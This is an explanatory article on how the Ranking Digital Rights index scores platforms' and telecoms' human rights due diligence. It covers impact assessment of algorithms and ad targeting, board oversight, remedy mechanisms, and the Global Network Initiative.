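# How Ranking Digital Rights judges tech companies' human rights due diligence

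## What the index asks and how a score is made

Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) is a non-profit research initiative that scores large internet platforms and telecommunications companies on what they publish about their respect for users' rights, chiefly freedom of expression and privacy. Rebecca MacKinnon, an author and internet freedom activist, founded it in 2013. It released its first ranking, the Corporate Accountability Index (now the RDR Index), in November 2015. Researchers score a company by reading its public documents, answering a fixed list of questions about them and averaging the answers. A score measures disclosure, meaning what the company states publicly, because the researchers do not inspect its internal practice.

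The first index covered eight internet and eight telecommunications companies on 31 indicators, RDR's term for the individual standards it expects a company to meet. Ranking Digital Rights' *The RDR Standards Story* (2023) traces how the list grew. The largest change came in 2020, when the number of indicators rose from 35 to 58. RDR had concluded that much of the harm from large platforms came from their business model and not just from negligence, so it added standards on targeted advertising (ads shown to people based on data collected or inferred about them) and algorithmic systems (systems that use algorithms or machine learning to automate, optimize or personalize decisions). The new standards lowered most companies' totals that year, so comparing totals from before 2020 with later ones is misleading. In 2022 RDR split the index in two, partly because readers found a 26-company ranking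 too dense. The latest editions are the 2025 Big Tech Edition and the 2026 Telco Giants Edition.

RDR was based at New America, a US research organisation, until 1 January 2024, when it moved to the World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks 2,000 companies on their contribution to the UN's development goals, according to the Alliance's *Transition of Ranking Digital Rights from New America*. It became independent in April 2026. Ranking Digital Rights' *RDR embraces autonomy and community power* names Superbloom Design as its fiscal sponsor, which provides its legal and financial structure. The 2026 telecom edition was RDR's first research release since becoming independent.

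RDR wants the ranking to change what companies do. Maréchal, who later joined RDR's staff, set out the reasoning in *Ranking Digital Rights* (2015): a poor score gives a company a reason to improve before the next edition, the indicators give it concrete steps to take, and the ranking helps investors tell real commitment from lip service.

### The standard behind the questions

RDR bases its questions largely on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Maréchal recounts that after the UN's human rights body could not agree on a binding treaty for companies, Secretary-General Kofi Annan appointed the Harvard professor John Ruggie to find something that business would accept. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the resulting 31 principles in June 2011. They are not legally binding. They rest on three pillars: states have a duty to protect human rights, companies have a responsibility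 to respect them, and victims need better access to remedy.

For companies, the core of the United Nations text is Principle 15, under which they should have a policy commitment to human rights, a due diligence process, and processes for remedying harm they have caused or contributed to. Human rights due diligence is the continuing process by which a company finds, prevents, mitigates and accounts for its harm to people's rights. Principle 17 divides it into four activities: assessing actual and potential impacts, acting on the findings, tracking whether the response works, and communicating what the company has done.

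The United Nations' *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), an interpretive guide to the principles, defines a company's human rights risks as the risks that its operations pose to people. Business readers may know "due diligence" as the checking of risks to a buyer or investor, but studying a company's exposure to lawsuits over facial recognition, for example, would not by itself count as human rights due diligence. The guide treats severity as the main factor in weighing human rights risks, ahead of probability. It uses "remedy" to mean both the process of putting a harm right and the outcome, which could be an apology, compensation or a guarantee that the harm will not recur.

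A human rights impact assessment (HRIA), one tool of due diligence, is a systematic review of how a product, policy or practice affects people's rights. Under Principle 18, a company should repeat these assessments regularly, including before a product launch or major policy change, and consult the people it may affect.

The principles give some support for judging due diligence only by public statements, as RDR does. Under them, companies should "know and show" that they respect human rights, and Principle 21 requires them to communicate enough for outsiders to evaluate whether their response is adequate. A company that assesses its impacts well but discloses nothing about the assessment has not met the "show" requirement, and RDR gives it no credit. Principle 21 also allows for commercial confidentiality, however, so silence on a particular detail is not always a failing.

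RDR is also narrower in scope than the UN principles, which cover all internationally recognized human rights. It concentrates on expression, information and privacy, and since 2020 also on discrimination. Ranking Digital Rights' *2020 RDR Index methodology* expressly excludes labor and environmental rights, so a high score doesn't show how a company treats its warehouse staff or content moderators.

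### The governance indicators and their neighbours

Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) words each indicator as a norm ("The company should…") and divides it into elements, which are questions about whether the company meets that norm. The letter in an indicator's name marks its category, and the due diligence standards are in G, for governance. The summary below follows the current wording in RDR's *Methods & Standards*.

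| Indicator | What RDR looks for in public documents |
|---|---|
| G1. Policy commitment | An explicit commitment to freedom of expression and privacy as human rights, including in the development and use of algorithmic systems |
| G2. Governance and management oversight | Senior-level oversight of how the company affects these rights |
| G3. Internal implementation | Employee training and whistleblower programs that address them |
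| G4a–G4e. Human rights due diligence | Risk assessments of government regulation, policy enforcement, targeted advertising, algorithmic systems and zero-rating (exempting chosen services from a customer's data allowance) |
| G5. Stakeholder engagement | Systematic engagement with stakeholders, ideally through a multi-stakeholder human rights organization |
| G6a–G6b. Remedy and appeals | A clear way for users to complain and obtain remedy, and, on platforms, to appeal content moderation decisions |

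RDR added the lower-case letters in 2020, when it grouped new indicators into families to add standards without renumbering the old ones. For instance, G6a is the former G6, and G6b was new.

The other two categories concern what a company tells users about particular services. Freedom of expression and information (F) covers whether terms of service are easy to find, how the company enforces its rules, how it responds to government demands to remove content, and what it discloses about its ranking and recommendation algorithms. Privacy (P) covers the collection, inference, sharing and retention of user data, government demands for that data, and security. If each lettered indicator is counted separately, governance has 11 of the 58 indicators, freedom of expression has 24 and privacy has 23.

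### From public documents to an answer

The research has seven steps. One team collects a company's policies in the language of its operating market and drafts an answer to every element. A second team checks those answers against the documents. RDR's own staff settle the disagreements, then compare answers across companies so that similar statements get similar scores. The companies then see their preliminary results and can object. The staff review the objections, repeat the cross-company comparison and calculate the final scores. For the 2020 edition, 32 outside researchers from 17 countries took part.

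Companies can send written comments and additional documents, and many also discuss their results with RDR by phone. But RDR changes a score only if the company can point to a publicly available document that supports the change, so a private assurance that an assessment took place is not enough, even if it is true.

Researchers following Ranking Digital Rights' *2020 Research Process* score a disclosure as missing even when a government forbids the company to make it, and the accompanying analysis discusses the legal reasons. When a company's policies vary by country, researchers read the home-market version. They judge Meta, for example, on its privacy policy for users in the United States, so its score is weaker evidence about the policies that apply elsewhere.

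Each edition has a policy cut-off date, after which new company policies do not count. RDR tells companies the date well in advance. For the 2025 platform edition, it fell in August 2024, about eight months before publication. Researchers disregarded a transparency report that X, formerly Twitter, published in September 2024 because it came too late, according to RDR's *Score changes since 2022*. The cut-off for the 2026 telecom edition was 31 August 2025. By December 2026, the newest telecom scores are based on policies at least 15 months old, and the platform scores on policies more than two years old. Anyone using the scores to judge a company today would need to check what it has published since.

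### Working out a score: algorithmic systems

For each element, researchers choose one of five answers. "Yes" means that the disclosure fully meets the element and earns 100 points. "Partial" earns 50. "No disclosure found" earns 0, as does "no", which researchers use when the company has published something on the subject that specifically leaves out what the element requires. Researchers mark an element "N/A" if it does not apply to the company or service, and exclude it from the score. The indicator's score is the average of the remaining elements.

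Indicator G4d, on impact assessment of algorithmic systems, illustrates the rule with its eight elements. The table gives the 2026 answers for three telecom companies, from Ranking Digital Rights' *G4d. Impact assessment*. Axiata, a Malaysian group, has two columns because the parent company and the business below it have different answers.

| Does the company disclose that… | AT&T | América Móvil | Axiata, group | Axiata, operating company and services |
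|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. it assesses risks to freedom of expression and information? | Partial | Partial | None | Partial |
| 2. it assesses risks to privacy? | Partial | Partial | None | Partial |
| 3. it assesses risks of discrimination? | Partial | Partial | None | None |
| 4. it evaluates further when an assessment raises concerns? | Yes | None | None | None |
| 5. senior executives or board members consider the results in their decisions? | Yes | None | None | None |
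| 6. it conducts assessments on a regular schedule? | Partial | None | None | None |
| 7. an external third party assures the assessments? | None | None | None | None |
| 8. a credible organization has accredited that third party to a reputable human rights standard? | None | None | None | None |
| **Average** | **50** | **18.75** | **0** | **12.5** |

AT&T has two full and four partial answers, so it scores (2 × 100 + 4 × 50) ÷ 8 = 50%. América Móvil has three partial answers and no full ones, so its score is (3 × 50) ÷ 8 = 18.75%, which RDR rounds to 19%.

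Because the eight elements are weighted equally, the choice of elements matters a good deal. Two of them concern external assurance, in which an outside party checks the assessments. A company that fully met the other six but hired no assurer would score 75%. The UN principles are less strict about outside review, since Principle 18 lets a company draw on internal or independent expertise. RDR is more lenient about follow-up. In the indicator's opening statement, RDR expects companies to mitigate the risks they find, but none of the eight elements covers whether they did so or whether they tracked how well the response worked, as the UN principles call for.

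A company can earn credit with little text. Ranking Digital Rights' *G4(d). Impact assessment* includes guidance that companies need to disclose that they conduct assessments and what the process covers, but need not publish detailed results, which may contain sensitive information. Researchers may use sources such as sustainability reports, human rights policies and AI principles. A "yes" on element 1 is therefore evidence that a company describes an assessment process, but it doesn't show how good the assessment was.

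### Combining the levels of a company

A telecom group usually sells mobile and broadband services to consumers through operating companies it owns. RDR therefore answers the G4d elements separately for the parent group, the operating company in the home market, and each selected service. AT&T presents its group and its US operating company as one unit, so it has no separate operating-company row. América Móvil's answers are the same at every level, so averaging them doesn't change the score.

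Axiata's scores show the weighting more clearly. The company scores 0% at group level and 12.5% at every level below, and RDR reports 8% overall. In *11. Appendix*, the methodological annex to its 2018 edition, RDR defines a telecom company's score on G2, G3 and G4 as the average of its group, operating-company and services scores. For Axiata, that is (0 + 12.5 + 12.5) ÷ 3 = 8.3%, which rounds to the published figure. The current methodology page lists the same levels without the formula, but the 2026 numbers fit no obvious alternative. If each of Axiata's three services counted as much as the group, the result would be 10%. If the group score were left out, it would be 13%. Although the results page shows "NA" as Axiata's group average, all eight group-level answers are "no disclosure", which scores zero, and the overall score is 8% only if that zero is counted.

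The gap between the levels goes back to December 2022, when Axiata's Malaysian subsidiary Celcom merged with its rival Digi to form CelcomDigi. The new company adopted Digi's more open governance practices. According to Ranking Digital Rights' *Axiata Group Berhad*, CelcomDigi reported assessing the risks of "disruptive technologies", while the parent group disclosed nothing comparable. The Celcom services have the same marks as CelcomDigi. This matches a rule Ranking Digital Rights set out for the first index, under which researchers also record a higher-level disclosure at the levels below if it clearly applies there. A commitment by the parent can therefore receive credit at all three levels, but the rule does not work upwards, so the group's score stays at zero despite its subsidiary's good practice.

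Other governance indicators combine the levels differently. Under the 2018 rules, a telecom company's G1 and G5 scores are the average of its group and operating-company scores, and its G6 score uses only the service scores, because users who seek remedy typically do so through the service they use. Platforms have no operating-company level, so their G2 to G4 scores are the average of their group and service scores.

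The company's total is then the average of all the indicators that apply to it, not of the three category scores. In 2026, for example, Axiata scored 38% on governance, 4% on freedom of expression and 24% on privacy. The mean of those figures is 22%, but its total is 20%, because governance, its best category, has the fewest indicators. RDR conceded in 2023 that its final calculation "is not always intuitive". The five indicators on impact assessment make up less than a tenth of the full list, so a company can raise its total noticeably by publishing better privacy notices, without improving its due diligence. RDR also publishes thematic averages that it calls lenses, but the one on algorithmic transparency mixes G4d with questions about published policies and user controls. To judge a company's due diligence, a reader has to look at the individual indicators, and preferably at their elements,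 because AT&T's 50% would be the same if all eight of its answers had been "partial".

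## Judging whether a company assesses its impacts

RDR's first index, in 2015, had a single indicator on impact assessment. *C4. Impact assessment* divides it into nine elements. The first four cover what a company assesses: local laws, existing products, new products and markets, and the enforcement of its own terms of service. The other five cover how it does so, such as whether senior executives consider the results and whether an outside party checks the work. By 2018 RDR had renamed the indicator G4, and *G4. Impact assessment* has almost the same nine elements, rewritten as questions.

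### From one indicator to five

In 2019 RDR added an element on automated decision-making and another on targeted advertising. G4 now had 11 elements on very different subjects, and the score alone didn't reveal which of them a company had neglected. That October, after consulting more than 90 experts, RDR proposed splitting G4 into four indicators in a set of draft standards, Ranking Digital Rights' *RDR Corporate Accountability Index* (2019). The final list, in Ranking Digital Rights' *2020 Indicators* (2020), has five:

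- G4a covers government regulations and policies in the places where a company operates.
- G4b covers the company's enforcement of its own rules. RDR wants companies to look for harm from enforcing too little as well as from enforcing too much or unequally.
- G4c covers targeted advertising, which can discriminate when advertisers pick their audience by traits such as ethnicity, age or health. Outsiders see little of it, and companies have a financial incentive to deploy it quickly.
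- G4d covers algorithmic systems. Companies may develop them with people's data without informed consent, and personalization can lead to discrimination.
- G4e covers zero-rating, the exemption of chosen services from a data allowance, as in Facebook's Free Basics. RDR's concerns are that such programs favour some content over the rest and can serve to collect more user data. The indicator applies only to companies that offer them.

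Elements 5 and 6 of G4a now cover new products and markets, although the indicator's title mentions only governments and regulations. These elements are limited to risks to expression and privacy. Discrimination is covered in G4d, which has no element on whether the company made its assessment before launch. A company could therefore meet every element of both indicators without saying that it checks a new AI feature for discrimination before releasing it, which is when the check should happen under the UN Guiding Principles.

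The split also increased the penalty for disclosing nothing. In 2019, a company that published nothing about assessing targeted advertising missed one of 11 elements in one of 35 indicators, and lost roughly a quarter of a point out of 100. From 2020, it scored zero on one of 58 indicators and lost about 1.7 points. RDR introduced other indicators on advertising and algorithms at the same time, and Ndiwalana writes in *User data fuels Big Tech's algorithms, and there's no opting out* that most companies shared close to nothing about how they used algorithms. Near-zero scores on new indicators lower a company's average even if its policies haven't changed. Between 2019 and 2020, Telefónica's total fell from 57% to 49% and Vodafone's from 52% to 42%.

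### What a company has to publish

Since 2015, RDR has asked companies to describe their assessment process but has not asked them to publish detailed results. The process can have another name, such as "privacy impact assessment", and still count if it has the features that the elements describe.

RDR's advice to companies is more demanding than its scoring. Ranking Digital Rights' *2020 Recommendations* (2020) says companies should publish the results of their assessments as far as they can without jeopardizing human rights, but a company that doesn't do this can still get full marks on all five indicators. The recommendations also say governments should require companies to disclose their findings and the steps they are taking to reduce the risks.

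A company can earn partial credit with much less. In 2026 América Móvil and the Emirati group e& both scored 19% on G4d. *Telecommunications companies*, RDR's 2022 report card, noted that América Móvil had first committed to privacy impact assessments in a company-wide privacy policy. The company has since added a clause committing it to data protection impact assessments when "processing data using AI", according to *Signal vs. noise*, Ucciferri's RDR essay on telecom companies and AI. Researchers gave it a "partial" for assessing risks to privacy, expression and discrimination. A data protection assessment could turn up discrimination, but it is harder to see why the clause would earn half credit on expression. The researchers may have also relied on other documents, though Ucciferri mentions none.

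The e& statement is weaker still. In its 2024 annual report, the company says its responsible AI principles require the development and use of AI to follow current privacy and data protection rules. The company thus promises to obey the law, but it does not describe an assessment or explain who looks for risks and at what stage. Ucciferri calls the two disclosures "isolated and non-committal examples", yet RDR counts both companies among the six telecoms that assess their AI or algorithmic systems. A score of around 20% on one of these indicators may mean only that the company has mentioned the subject.

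### Government rules, new products and new markets

Companies disclose most about the effects of government rules. In 2022 Microsoft was the only one of 14 platforms with a perfect score on any due diligence indicator, and it was for G4a, which covers those rules (Abrougui, Dheere and colleagues, *Key Findings from the 2022 RDR Big Tech Scorecard*, 2022). Apple, Tencent, Twitter and Yandex also published a little more about them that year. By 2025 the three Chinese companies that RDR had assessed before, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, were all regularly assessing government regulation (Ranking Digital Rights, *Executive Summary*, 2025). Abrougui and colleagues found companies far less interested in the risks of their own products and operations. This may be because G4a lets a company discuss harm that starts with a government, while the other four indicators are about its own decisions and,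 for advertising, its own income.

Telecom companies have made the most progress in disclosing that they assess risks at all. In 2019, eight of the 24 companies in the index gave no indication that they conducted any risk assessments, and all eight were telecoms, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Governance* (2019). In 2026, all 12 telecoms disclosed some form of assessment, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* (2026). Eleven of them indicated that it covered expression or privacy. The exception was Ooredoo, whose human rights policy didn't specify either right.

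The most detailed findings on new products and markets date from 2019. Telefónica and Verizon Media, the owner of Yahoo, both disclosed that they assessed risks when they launched services or entered markets. Apple disclosed such assessments only for privacy. Twitter said its Trust and Safety team considered the impact of such decisions but did not disclose whether it conducted systematic human rights impact assessments. Ranking Digital Rights gave Facebook credit for some due diligence but said its assessments still had to cover existing products, rule enforcement, automated decision-making and targeted advertising. It did not list new products among these gaps.

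Google's plans for China are harder to judge. In August 2018 the news site The Intercept reported that Google executives were secretly working on a censored search engine for the country. RDR linked the plan to gaps in Google's governance in an article that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a non-profit that tracks companies' human rights records, republished as *Ranking Digital Rights 2019 index finds tech companies 'still failing' to curb abuse on privacy and free expression* (2019). Elements 5 and 6 are meant to cover decisions to enter new markets. But researchers who read only public documents can't discover a secret project, so a "yes" on these elements can't show that a company assessed a particular market.

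Assessments of existing services can also come late. Facebook decided to assess its impact in Palestine only after the violence of May and June 2021. Abrougui and colleagues describe this as part of a pattern in which US companies conduct due diligence in the Global South mainly after the fact. G4a measures whether a company assesses existing products and does so on a regular schedule, so an occasional assessment after a crisis should not get full credit.

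### Enforcement of a company's own rules

In 2019 only three of 24 companies, Microsoft, Telefónica and Verizon Media, disclosed that they assessed how enforcing their terms of service affected users' rights. Facebook and Google offered no evidence of doing so, although both were regularly in the news for how they policed content. In 2025 RDR again found that some of the largest platforms did not regularly assess their policy enforcement.

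A good score or ranking can hide how little a company discloses about assessing its impacts. Twitter ranked first among the platforms in 2022, with 56 points out of 100, but it disclosed nothing about due diligence on its policy enforcement or its targeted advertising. Vodafone scored 62% for governance in 2026, with a strong human rights commitment, senior oversight and staff training. Ranking Digital Rights' *Vodafone Group Plc* notes that the company did not disclose whether its assessments covered policy enforcement, targeted advertising, algorithms or zero-rating, which are four of the five G4 indicators.

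### Targeted advertising

RDR has found less evidence that companies assess the risks of targeted advertising than that they assess those of algorithmic systems. None of the 24 companies in the 2019 index clearly disclosed that it assessed the risks of targeted advertising. RDR then tested its draft indicators on eight companies in a pilot study, *RDR Corporate Accountability Index* (2020), and again found none that did. It gave no scores because the indicators were still drafts.

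Abrougui and colleagues concluded that none of the 14 platforms ranked in 2022 had announced a comprehensive human rights impact assessment of its ad targeting, and that none had improved since the previous ranking. Meta came closest with a civil rights audit published in 2020, but the audit centred on the United States and covered only the potential discriminatory effects of ad targeting, not the effects on expression or privacy. In 2022, RDR supported shareholder resolutions asking Alphabet and Meta to assess the human rights impact of their ad targeting.

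By 2025 Alphabet was the only one of the 14 platforms with a relevant disclosure. Google had commissioned a civil rights audit that included content moderation on its advertising platforms. RDR considered the disclosure limited, and it was unclear whether the audit was part of a systematic process. Moderating ad content also addresses only part of the problem, since an advertiser can use a job ad with harmless content to discriminate by choosing who sees it.

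In 2026 all 12 telecoms acknowledged using targeted advertising, but only Telefónica stated that it assessed the effects of this advertising on expression and privacy. Even AT&T, which had the second-highest score on algorithmic systems, had not extended its assessments to targeted advertising, and Ranking Digital Rights' *Telecommunications companies* (2026) recommends that it do so.

### Algorithmic systems

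In 2019, three of the 24 companies disclosed something about assessing automated decision-making, but their disclosures were very uneven. Telefónica included it in its regular human rights impact assessment process. Deutsche Telekom said it considered privacy risks but did not mention freedom of expression. Microsoft said it assessed its development of AI but did not explain whether this covered services such as Bing or Outlook. The same three companies received credit in the 2020 pilot. By then, Telefónica clearly disclosed that it assessed risks to freedom of expression, privacy and non-discrimination, and that it did further evaluation when it found concerns.

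Ndiwalana reports that fewer than half of platforms assessed their algorithmic systems in 2020, 2022 or 2025. By 2025, Meta was disclosing somewhat more about risks to expression, and Alphabet and Tencent were disclosing somewhat more about discrimination risks, but researchers no longer found any disclosure from Microsoft on discrimination risks.

Six of the 12 telecoms disclosed such assessments in 2026, and América Móvil, Axiata and e& did so for the first time. RDR found these disclosures typically brief and short on detail. The scores on G4d vary widely:

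| Company | G4d score, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Telefónica | 88% |
| AT&T | 50% |
| América Móvil | 19% |
| e& | 19% |
| Deutsche Telekom | 13% |
| Axiata | 8% |
| Bharti Airtel, MTN, Ooredoo, Orange, Telenor, Vodafone | 0% |

The average is about 16%, but without Telefónica it would be 10%. Telefónica got a full "yes" on all eight elements except the last, which covers whether the outside party that assures its assessments is accredited to a reputable human rights standard.

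A company's commitment to human rights in AI is a poor guide to whether it assesses its systems. Ucciferri lists six telecoms that make the commitment explicitly. Three of them, América Móvil, Deutsche Telekom and Telefónica, get some credit for assessment, but MTN, Telenor and Vodafone score zero on G4d. AT&T, Axiata and e& also get some credit, although they have only general AI principles.

Legal duties don't guarantee disclosure either. A 2017 French law made human rights risk assessment mandatory for Orange, which still scores zero. The company may assess its algorithms without disclosing it.

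### Why the counts are not a trend

Set side by side, the findings on advertising and algorithms look like a time series, but they come from different groups of companies.

| Edition | Companies | Assess targeted advertising | Assess algorithmic systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 index | 24 platforms and telecoms | None | 3 |
| 2020 pilot | 5 US platforms, 3 European telecoms | None | 3 |
| 2022 platforms | 14 | None comprehensively | Fewer than half |
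| 2025 platforms | 14 | 1, in limited form | Fewer than half |
| 2026 telecoms | 12 | 1 | 6 |

RDR found the same three companies assessing algorithms in 2019 and in the pilot, but they made up 13% of the companies evaluated in 2019 and 38% of those in the pilot. RDR had included European telecoms in the pilot because they were among the few companies known to assess their algorithms. The two groups of 14 platforms also differ, because RDR dropped Yahoo and added ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, for 2025. The questions changed too, from a single element on automated decisions in 2019 to eight in G4d.

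Following one company or one sector is safer. Three of the six telecoms in 2026 were reporting on impact assessment for the first time, so disclosure among telecoms has grown. Whether actual assessment has grown as much is less certain, given how little América Móvil and e& had to publish.

### When disclosures lapse or narrow

A company can lose credit when its disclosures become outdated, even if it hasn't withdrawn them. RDR treats some of the advertising disclosures in Meta's 2020 civil rights audit as outdated. Meta published a blog post in 2023 about a framework for assessing civil rights impacts, but gave little further information. Microsoft has not updated its report on its most serious human rights issues since 2017. RDR judged both companies less open in 2025 about whether they assess the impacts of targeted advertising. It is reasonable to stop giving credit for an old assessment,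 because advertising systems change quickly and the UN principles call for repeated assessments. But RDR's judgment doesn't prove that either company had stopped assessing these impacts.

Telefónica's reversal came from changes in both its practices and its public statements. It stopped commissioning its HRIAs from BSR, a human rights and social responsibility consultancy, and switched to the consulting firm Deloitte. Its public documents no longer named a credible human rights organization as external assurer, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Telefónica, S.A.* That omission probably explains the one element it missed on G4d. It also removed its commitment to consider the enforcement of its own policies in its assessments, which affects G4b. RDR seems to have regarded BSR as both conducting and assuring the earlier assessments. If so, a second party did not necessarily check BSR's work.

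These changes contributed to the first fall in Telefónica's governance score since RDR began evaluating the company. But its total score stayed at its 2022 level of 57%, because RDR also re-evaluated several elements, which offset the decline.

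## Judging board oversight and remedy

An impact assessment does little for users if nobody senior has to act on it, or if the people harmed have nowhere to complain. RDR scores senior oversight in indicator G2, complaints and remedy in G6a, and appeals against content moderation decisions in G6b.

### What counts as oversight

In G2's six elements, RDR looks for responsibility at three levels: the board of directors, the executive team and the managers below it. Each level has one element for freedom of expression and one for privacy. RDR defines oversight as formal supervisory authority that a company's governance documents or decision-making processes assign to a particular committee, team, program or officer.

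In 2015 RDR expected a board committee, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *C2. Governance and management oversight*, but it now also accepts another clear public explanation of how board members oversee these issues. The description of their duties should still name both rights, so a statement that the board oversees "ESG" (environmental, social and governance matters) is too vague for full credit. Telefónica's statement that a board-level committee has overseen sustainability matters since 2002 would not be enough on its own either.

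The result for e& shows why RDR asks about privacy and freedom of expression separately. RDR found that the company disclosed oversight of privacy at all three levels but did not explicitly extend this to freedom of expression. A company with full marks for privacy and none for expression would score 50% on G2. The privacy marks are probably easier to earn, because data protection laws give companies a reason to put someone in charge of privacy.

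G2 doesn't cover what the overseers do with their authority. A company can get full marks without disclosing how often its board discusses these rights, or whether the board has ever changed a decision because of them.

### Which companies disclose it

In 2019, most companies in the index disclosed too little about governance and oversight, according to an article republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Some of the largest gains since then have come from companies that started near the bottom. *Why Chinese tech giants are racing to improve transparency* (Zhang, 2025) reports that between 2022 and 2025, Alibaba's governance score rose by 21 points, Tencent's by nearly 15 and Baidu's by 11. Alibaba introduced a top-down oversight mechanism for privacy, and Baidu described a three-tier structure for monitoring ESG issues, including human rights.

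Ooredoo gained more than 14 points on governance between 2022 and 2026. Ranking Digital Rights' *Ooredoo Q.P.S.C* notes that Ooredoo's 2024 ESG report made the board and senior management responsible for privacy. Better oversight disclosures explain only part of gains this large, because G2, the oversight indicator, is one of 11 governance indicators and can add at most nine or ten points to the governance score. Ooredoo also published its first AI principles and described privacy training for employees, and Alibaba made its first human rights commitment.

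Deutsche Telekom has a much better governance score, 54%, but still falls short on board oversight. Ranking Digital Rights' *Deutsche Telekom AG* recommends that the company demonstrate clear oversight of risks to expression and privacy by its Supervisory Board, the body that monitors executives at large German companies.

X, by contrast, stopped disclosing any oversight structure for human rights or information about its engagement with stakeholders after Elon Musk took the company private. Its total fell by 14.6 points, the largest drop in the index's history, according to Ranking Digital Rights. The published totals fell by 16 points, from 56% to 40%, but RDR calculated the smaller figure after re-evaluating some of the 2022 answers. In a separate check in August 2025, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025) found no evidence of board or executive oversight at X, or of a senior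 person responsible for human rights.

ByteDance, the other privately held platform company in the 2025 edition, did almost as badly. TikTok pledged to uphold human rights, but Ranking Digital Rights (2025) found that its parent committed only to protecting user privacy.

The World Benchmarking Alliance lists platforms and telecoms together, although their scores come from different editions. The table adds four telecoms from RDR's 2026 report cards.

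| Company | Edition | Governance | Freedom of expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telefónica | 2026 | 80% | 39% |
| MTN | 2026 | 67% | 35% |
| Meta | 2025 | 64% | 38% |
| América Móvil | 2026 | 64% | 22% |
| Vodafone | 2026 | 62% | 24% |
| Microsoft | 2025 | 59% | 44% |
| Alphabet | 2025 | 58% | 44% |
| Deutsche Telekom | 2026 | 54% | 16% |
| Apple | 2025 | 50% | 22% |
| Kakao | 2025 | 48% | 42% |
| e& | 2026 | 39% | 9% |
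| Ooredoo | 2026 | 24% | 6% |
| ByteDance | 2025 | 11% | 54% |
| X | 2025 | 9% | 49% |

The two companies with the lowest governance scores here have the highest scores on freedom of expression. ByteDance's 54% comes largely from TikTok's detailed transparency reports. A governance score is therefore a poor guide to how much a company tells users about removing their posts.

### What RDR expects on complaints and appeals

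G6a has nine elements. RDR asks whether users can complain about harm to their freedom of expression, whether the company explains how it provides remedy, how many such complaints it receives, and whether it shows evidence of providing remedy. It repeats these four questions for privacy, and the ninth element covers timeframes.

RDR is less strict about wording here than in G2. It does not require a complaint mechanism to mention freedom of expression or privacy, as long as users can clearly bring any type of human rights grievance to it. A company that describes its complaint channels, procedures and timeframes but publishes no results would score five out of nine, or 56%, without showing that anyone had obtained remedy.

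Ranking Digital Rights' *G6(b). Process for content moderation appeals* lists 11 elements that cover an appeal from start to finish. Under these, a company should notify the user promptly, say when appeals are not allowed, and explain how it reviews appeals and how long this takes. At least one person who had no part in the original decision should review the appeal. The user should be able to submit more information and should receive reasons for the outcome. The company should also disclose the role of automation and publish data on appeals and their results.

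G6b covers only users whose own posts or accounts a company has restricted. If someone reports threats and the platform leaves them up, that person has no appeal under G6b and has to rely on the general complaint mechanism in G6a.

Principle 31 of the UN Guiding Principles lists eight criteria for an effective company grievance mechanism. RDR cites it in G6a but covers the criteria unevenly:

| UN criterion | Closest match in G6a and G6b |
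|---|---|
| Legitimate: users trust it, and it is accountable for fair conduct | Partial: a new human reviewer for appeals |
| Accessible: people know of it and get help with barriers to using it | Partial: a clear way to complain, but no element on help |
| Predictable: known steps, timeframes and possible outcomes | Strong: procedures and timeframes in both indicators |
| Equitable: complainants have the information and advice they need | Partial: reasons for decisions and a chance to add information |
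| Transparent: parties hear about progress, and the public about performance | Strong on performance: complaint numbers and evidence of remedy |
| Rights-compatible: outcomes accord with human rights | None |
| A source of learning: the company uses complaints to prevent new harm | None |
| Based on dialogue: users help to shape the mechanism | None, though G5 covers stakeholder engagement in general |

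A high score on remedy therefore does not show that the outcomes were fair, or that the company fixed whatever caused the complaints.

### What companies disclose about remedy

Meta has the highest governance score of any platform, but its remedy procedures have gaps. Access Now, a digital rights group that writes to the ranked companies with recommendations from Ranking Digital Rights (RDR), asked Meta in 2025 to make its remedy mechanisms cover all violations of freedom of expression, to let users submit privacy complaints, and to let Messenger and WhatsApp users appeal content moderation decisions. RDR had already found in 2020 that Facebook fell short on remedy, despite creating the Oversight Board, which reviews some of its content decisions.

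Meta replied that users already had ways to seek remedy and that its end-to-end encrypted services posed different challenges from its public platforms. It had raised a similar objection in 2022. Ranking Digital Rights' *Meta Can Do Better, If They Try* (2022) answered that Messenger was not yet an encrypted service and that even WhatsApp should be open about account restrictions and automated filtering. Meta has since made encryption the default on Messenger, which strengthens its case where it can't read the messages. But a company that suspends an account can offer an appeal without reading the user's messages.

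Among the telecoms, Deutsche Telekom improved its disclosure by publishing a seven-step complaint process and totals for tip-offs and confirmed misconduct. Those totals are weak evidence of remedy for users, since misconduct can cover much more than violations of expression and privacy. Ooredoo disclosed more about the number of privacy complaints it received, though still not much. The mechanism at e& accepts complaints about both expression and privacy, but RDR could not tell how the company processed them or provided remedy.

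The thematic average for "user agency" in Ranking Digital Rights' *Data Explorer* (2025) covers G6 and nine other indicator families, on subjects such as access to policies and control over data. X ranks first with 53% and Meta fourth with 45%, but neither figure shows how the company handles complaints.

A published procedure may also be hard to use. EU DisinfoLab (2022), a non-profit that studies disinformation, concluded that platforms' practices made it harder for the average user to seek redress and that platforms' reporting on appeals was incomplete. It noted that the EU's Digital Services Act would require online platforms to provide an internal complaint system. An appeals process for EU users may therefore reflect a legal duty more than a voluntary commitment.

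### The Global Network Initiative

RDR cannot look inside a company, but the Global Network Initiative (GNI) can to some extent. GNI's members include companies, civil society groups, academics and investors, and it concentrates on how companies respond to government demands that affect expression and privacy. Member companies agree to an independent assessment. Under the Global Network Initiative (2025) guide, the assessment combines a review of the company's procedures with case studies. After a review meeting and a committee's initial findings, GNI's board makes a determination, and both GNI and the company report publicly. Ndiwalana writes in *Telcos hang up on multistakeholder accountability to facilitate government demands* that members can also share information they consider too risky to publish.

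Telefónica left GNI in 2022, and Vodafone and MTN left in 2024–25. Only two of the 12 ranked telecoms, Orange and Telenor, are still members. Vodafone promised to keep following GNI's principles, but GNI no longer assesses whether it does. Civil society groups also lost a forum for raising problems with these companies, some of which operate under authoritarian governments.

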